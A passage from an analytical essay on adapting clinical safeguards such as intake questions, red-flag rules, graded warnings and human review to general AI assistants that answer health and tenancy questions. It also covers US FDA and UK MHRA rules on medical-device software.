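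| Abstention | Cedars-Sinai Connect withheld advice in 21% of eligible visits, though nobody checked whether that advice was wrong | A physician who saw the patient anyway | No | Carries over with changes |
| Graded warnings | Nairobi clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, but a later trial found no clear benefit to patients | Coaching, and a clinician who could still change the plan | It can grade its warnings, but nobody coaches the user | Carries over with changes |
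| The user's own judgement first | Wrong advice did less damage in some experiments | Enough knowledge to form a judgement | Often not | Does not carry over |
| Review by a professional | Physicians at Cedars-Sinai learned facts that patients had left out of the chat | A professional responsible for the patient | Only if it hands the user over to one | Does not carry over |
| Fixed rules for red flags | No case tested these alone; Penda's rules for common conditions, with other efforts, raised care that followed guidelines from 40% to over 90% | Facts in a form the rules could use | Yes, if the user mentions them | Carries over |
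| Testing at the place of use | Michigan measured the sepsis alarm's discrimination at 0.63, where Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 | Records of what happened to the patients | Companies have the conversations but seldom the outcomes | Carries over with changes |
| Recall after an error | After the QRISK2 fault, practices had about 100 patients each to review | Correct data to recalculate from, and a doctor to contact the patient | No | Does not carry over |

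### Questions without a known complaint

The Leeds doctors knew before they picked up a form that the patient had abdominal pain. A general assistant gets messages about anything, so it may be impossible to write its questions in advance.

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes that clinical software sort messages by topic first. A classifier identifies the topic, and the program then gives the main model only the instructions for that topic. The paper argues that a model follows a single prompt less reliably when developers keep adding rules and exceptions to it.

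Sorting can also go wrong. If the feverish man writes that he has flu, the assistant will load its questions about flu, even if he has something else. So it also needs a few questions for everyone who asks about their health, covering age, long-term illnesses, regular medicines, pregnancy and major operations. In Google's study of health records, a short summary helped as much as the full notes, which suggests that such a list could be enough.

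These questions take less of the user's time if the assistant saves the answers. If answering them once takes a minute and someone asks about their health 20 times a year, that averages three seconds per request. Saved answers go out of date, so the assistant has to show them to the user now and then. Some people will refuse to answer, and the assistant should then treat the fact as unknown.

With those changes, structured questions are worth keeping. The trial in the Google Health app is the best evidence, because the same model gathered context more thoroughly when it followed set steps.

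### Rules for red flags

Fixed rules carry over most easily because they need neither a clinician nor an institution, but they do need usable facts. The Canadian prescribing rules found few problems, largely because the patients' problem lists were so incomplete. A language model can help by interpreting "I can't get my chin to my chest" as a stiff neck, and a fixed rule can then determine the advice.

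Leaving that decision to the model is riskier. ChatGPT Health identified the raised carbon dioxide in the man with asthma but still usually advised him to wait a day or two. A rule that sends anyone to hospital if their carbon dioxide is raised during an asthma attack would have overridden this advice. Zabolotnii and colleagues want fixed rules at the centre of clinical software because these behave the same way every time and people can inspect them.

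The list of rules has to be short, though. Suppose each rule gives a false alarm in 0.5% of conversations, independently of the others. With 20 rules, about 10% of conversations would have at least one false alarm, and with 100 rules, about 39% would.

A rule also can't be triggered by a fact that nobody has mentioned. In the Oxford trial, the participant who left out how suddenly the headache began did mention a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, so a rule for that combination would have worked. But a rule about missing spleens wouldn't help the feverish man until somebody asked him about past operations.

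### Partial answers and refusals

The label "limited QRISK3 score" works only if staff explain it. An assistant has to put the explanation in its reply, including whether the missing information could raise or lower the result. It could write, for example, "This score leaves out your medicines and any mental illness. Those can only raise it, so it's worth asking your practice for the full score."

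Abstention is harder to transfer to general assistants because no clinician is waiting to see the user. The Oxford trial gives some reason to doubt the common worry that people whom an assistant turns away will go somewhere worse. Its control group, who mostly used search engines and trusted websites, did at least as well as the chatbot users. But the trial tested models from 2024, and users lose more from a refusal as the advice improves. Some people also use chatbots because they feel uncomfortable talking to anyone about the problem, and they may not go anywhere else if the assistant turns them away.

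An assistant can withhold only the risky part of an answer instead of refusing altogether. For example, it could tell someone that it can't say whether staying home is safe, then explain where to go tonight and what to tell the staff there.

### Warnings that people stop reading

Many health questions are not urgent. If one in 50 were urgent and an assistant ended every reply by telling the user to seek urgent care, the warning would be right 2% of the time, compared with 12% for the sepsis alerts in Michigan. Regular users would soon learn to skip it.

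Grading warnings helps only if most replies carry no urgent warning. But people may then take the absence of a warning to mean that all is well, as the students with faulty prescribing software apparently did. A reply without an urgent warning should therefore name the few changes that would make the problem urgent.

Penda's clinicians in Nairobi often ignored the red warnings before Penda began coaching them. A person at home gets no coaching, so an assistant has to put an urgent warning first and give the reason in the same sentence. Nobody has shown that this would work as well as Penda's coaching.

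### Judgements that users can't make

Recording a judgement before seeing the assistant's answer protects only people who can form one. Many participants in the Oxford study couldn't tell which of a chatbot's suggestions were relevant, and they tended to underestimate urgency. A user's early guess can also influence the assistant, as the clinicians' diagnoses did in Everett's trial.

It is safer to ask people first for what they can observe, such as when a pain started and whether it is getting worse, and not to ask what they think it is. In the skin disease experiments, members of the public did worse with a wrong suggestion if they saw it before making their own guess, so even an untrained guess seems to give some protection. But those participants had photographs to judge from, and someone with chest pain has much less to go on.

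Professional review has a different problem, the number of users. Suppose each of the 300 million people who use ChatGPT for health questions in a week asked one question, and clinicians reviewed 1% of the questions for five minutes each. That would take 250,000 hours, or about 7,000 clinicians working 35 hours a week. Reviewing 0.1% would take about 700 clinicians, which a large company could probably afford.

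Zabolotnii and colleagues suggest a way to choose which cases people review. Cheap models do the first sorting, stronger models examine the doubtful cases, and people see only those that remain unresolved or carry high stakes. This spares reviewers many false alarms, but a message that looks like ordinary flu might never reach them.

Human review can also become less reliable, even in a clinic. MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, from a programme that examines how to regulate AI medical products, warns that people may scrutinize a system less once they are used to it being accurate. A general assistant can refer some users to a professional, but it can't assume that a professional has checked its reply.

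### Testing and recall at home

The Michigan hospital could compare each sepsis alert with the patient's later record. People use a general assistant wherever they happen to be, so the nearest equivalent is a trial with ordinary people, like the one in Oxford. A company could go further than that trial by randomly varying its assistant's instructions and asking users a few days later what had happened. But the people who became seriously ill might be the least likely to reply, and only about 39% of Penda's patients answered a follow-up call.

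Testers would also need to repeat such a test often, because companies keep replacing their models. Outsiders can't always run the tests. Fraile Navarro's group, for example, couldn't get access to ChatGPT Health.

Recalling people affected by an error depends even more on an institution. After the QRISK2 fault, practices could run a corrected calculation on the patient's record and phone the patient. The company behind a general assistant may have the conversation, but it doesn't know which facts the user left out or what the user did next. Rerunning the question wouldn't establish the right answer either, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

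A few narrow errors would be easier to correct. One participant in the Oxford study, playing a patient in the United Kingdom, got the Australian emergency number. A company could search stored conversations for that mistake and message the people affected, but it couldn't find everyone its assistant had wrongly told to rest in the same way.

### What the law assumes about the user

American law makes the trained user part of the safeguard. In 2016 Congress removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify for this exemption, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must use medical information, such as symptoms or guidelines, to support recommendations to a health care professional. That professional must be able to review the basis for the advice independently rather than rely mainly on the software.

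The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version dates from January 29, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) gives a transcript. The FDA recommends that the software show the professional which data are missing or corrupted. It doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions, because the professional probably won't have time to check the advice. It also notes that automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

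In one of its examples, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble for a professional to consider. But the program stays under FDA oversight if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

A person deciding at two in the morning whether chest pain can wait has little time and usually no medical training. Consistent with this concern, the FDA states that software giving medical recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a medical device. But it keeps a list of lower-risk software for which it doesn't enforce the rules, including questionnaires that suggest what type of health care facility a user needs and checklists that turn symptoms into a list of possible conditions.

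It is less clear how this applies to a general assistant. The guidance deals only with tools for professionals and leaves a gap on consumer tools and AI, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said in January that companies can offer software that is "simply providing information" without FDA regulation, Becker's Hospital Review reported.

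OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* argues that this statement shouldn't settle whether the product is legally a medical device. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from other evidence, including its design and what the company knows about how customers use it. The argument about the definition is reasonable, but classifying ChatGPT Health as a medical device might change little, because the FDA already chooses not to enforce its rules against other software that suggests where to seek care.

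The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) argues that costly regulation of mental health chatbots would keep simple help from people who want it. But an FDA advisory panel hesitated to recommend a hypothetical therapy chatbot for higher-risk patients without a clinician's oversight, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The agency proposes judging risk by how directly the software steers or takes an action and how much harm a wrong output could do. Telling someone with chest pain to stay at home would rank high. But the paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale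 if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. That approach would suit an assistant poorly if its maker seldom learns what happened to the user.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not change policy. Comments on it closed on October 19, and the agency received hundreds (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing doctors and hospitals want device makers to be responsible for safety because they think the makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the American market currently uses generative AI in a regulated way.

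In Britain, whether software counts as a medical device depends mostly on the maker's stated purpose. According to the MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims, but a model that a developer has adapted for medical purposes probably is one. Under the MHRA's *Appendix 1*, a symptom checker for the public may be a device if it narrows the possible conditions to those that match the user's symptoms.

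As a result, a narrow program that asks about symptoms in a fixed order may need to meet device rules in Britain, while a general assistant that will discuss the same symptoms probably doesn't. A maker that adds a proper medical intake could therefore bring its assistant under stricter rules. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* notes that a maker's intentions don't always determine what a language model produces, so stated purpose is also a weak guide to risk.

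British policy may change. In September 2026 a national commission called for more proportionate rules that apply throughout a product's life, and the government has accepted its recommendations, according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026). Some of the public already rely on chatbots. In a survey cited by the MHRA (2025), just under one in ten people said chatbots were the source they used most often for health and care information.

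### What makers do, and what disclaimers achieve

OpenAI says physicians helped shape how urgently ChatGPT Health directs people to a clinician. It also says that it has made its newer models more likely to ask for missing context, and that it relies on users to correct their connected records. According to Reason, Anthropic works with the crisis service ThroughLine, whose mental health professionals help shape how Claude handles sensitive conversations.

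The crisis banner in ChatGPT Health resembles a fixed rule for red flags, but in the Mount Sinai test it disappeared when the researchers added normal blood results. A rule that showed the banner whenever a suicide method was mentioned would not have failed in that way.

A company can easily add a disclaimer that its product isn't for diagnosis or treatment. The disclaimer may help a careful reader, but many people ask chatbots about their symptoms anyway.

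The instructions in Lyell's prescribing experiment told students to check every warning, much as a disclaimer would. The students still missed most of the dangerous medicines that the software failed to flag. The experiment had no comparison group without those instructions, so we can't tell whether they helped.

Physicians' scores improved in the trial that showed them ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a coloured light for each of its suggestions. This comes closer to a proper test of a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. But a red light on a particular suggestion is far more informative than such a notice, so the trial provides little evidence that the notice works.

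*Ambient voice technology enabled products*, guidance from the British regulator MHRA, covers AI scribes, which turn speech into clinical notes. According to Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology (AI scribes)*, a general disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" is inadequate under the guidance if the maker could have reduced the risk through design. The guidance doesn't cover general assistants, but the same reasoning would favour asking users about past operations over showing them a disclaimer.

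### A tenant who wants to leave early

Some clinical safeguards can be useful outside medicine. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether they can move out early but doesn't mention the country, the type of contract or any dates.

In England, most private tenants can now leave on two months' notice, because a law that took effect in May 2026 ended their fixed terms. In Scotland, 28 days is usually enough for private tenancies that began in December 2017 or later. In some other places, a tenant with six months left may owe rent until the contract ends or the landlord finds someone else. At £1,000 a month, the difference between two months' rent and six is £4,000, which is easily enough to justify asking where the home is under the rule for asking.

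The assistant can recognize this request and keep a short set of questions for it. Where is the home? Does the landlord live there too? When did the tenancy start, and does the contract give an end date? Did anyone else sign it? Many tenants don't know the legal name for their contract, but they can answer these questions.

Fixed rules should flag tenants who are escaping violence, live somewhere dangerous, or have a landlord who wants them out within days. They may have other rights and may need help the same day, so the assistant should tell them where to get help before asking about dates.

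The assistant can give other tenants a useful partial answer immediately. It might write: "If you rent a whole flat from a private landlord in England, you can probably leave with two months' notice. This may not apply if you're a lodger or live in student housing. Don't hand back the keys or stop paying rent until we've checked." The reply includes its assumptions and one warning about the mistake that could do the most harm.

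Some questions would still need a human adviser. If the tenant wants to leave without notice because the landlord hasn't fixed the heating, the answer may depend on letters and local rules that the assistant hasn't seen. The assistant can decline to answer that question, suggest a housing adviser, and help the tenant put the letters in order. It shouldn't assume that the adviser will correct its earlier advice, because the tenant may never call.

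The tenant could also upload the contract, much as a patient can connect a medical record. The contract would supply the dates and any clause about leaving early, but even a genuine contract can be out of date. A two-year contract signed in England in 2025 may state a fixed term that no longer binds the tenant. An assistant that relied only on the contract would tell the tenant to stay, as would one whose knowledge of English law stopped before May 2026.
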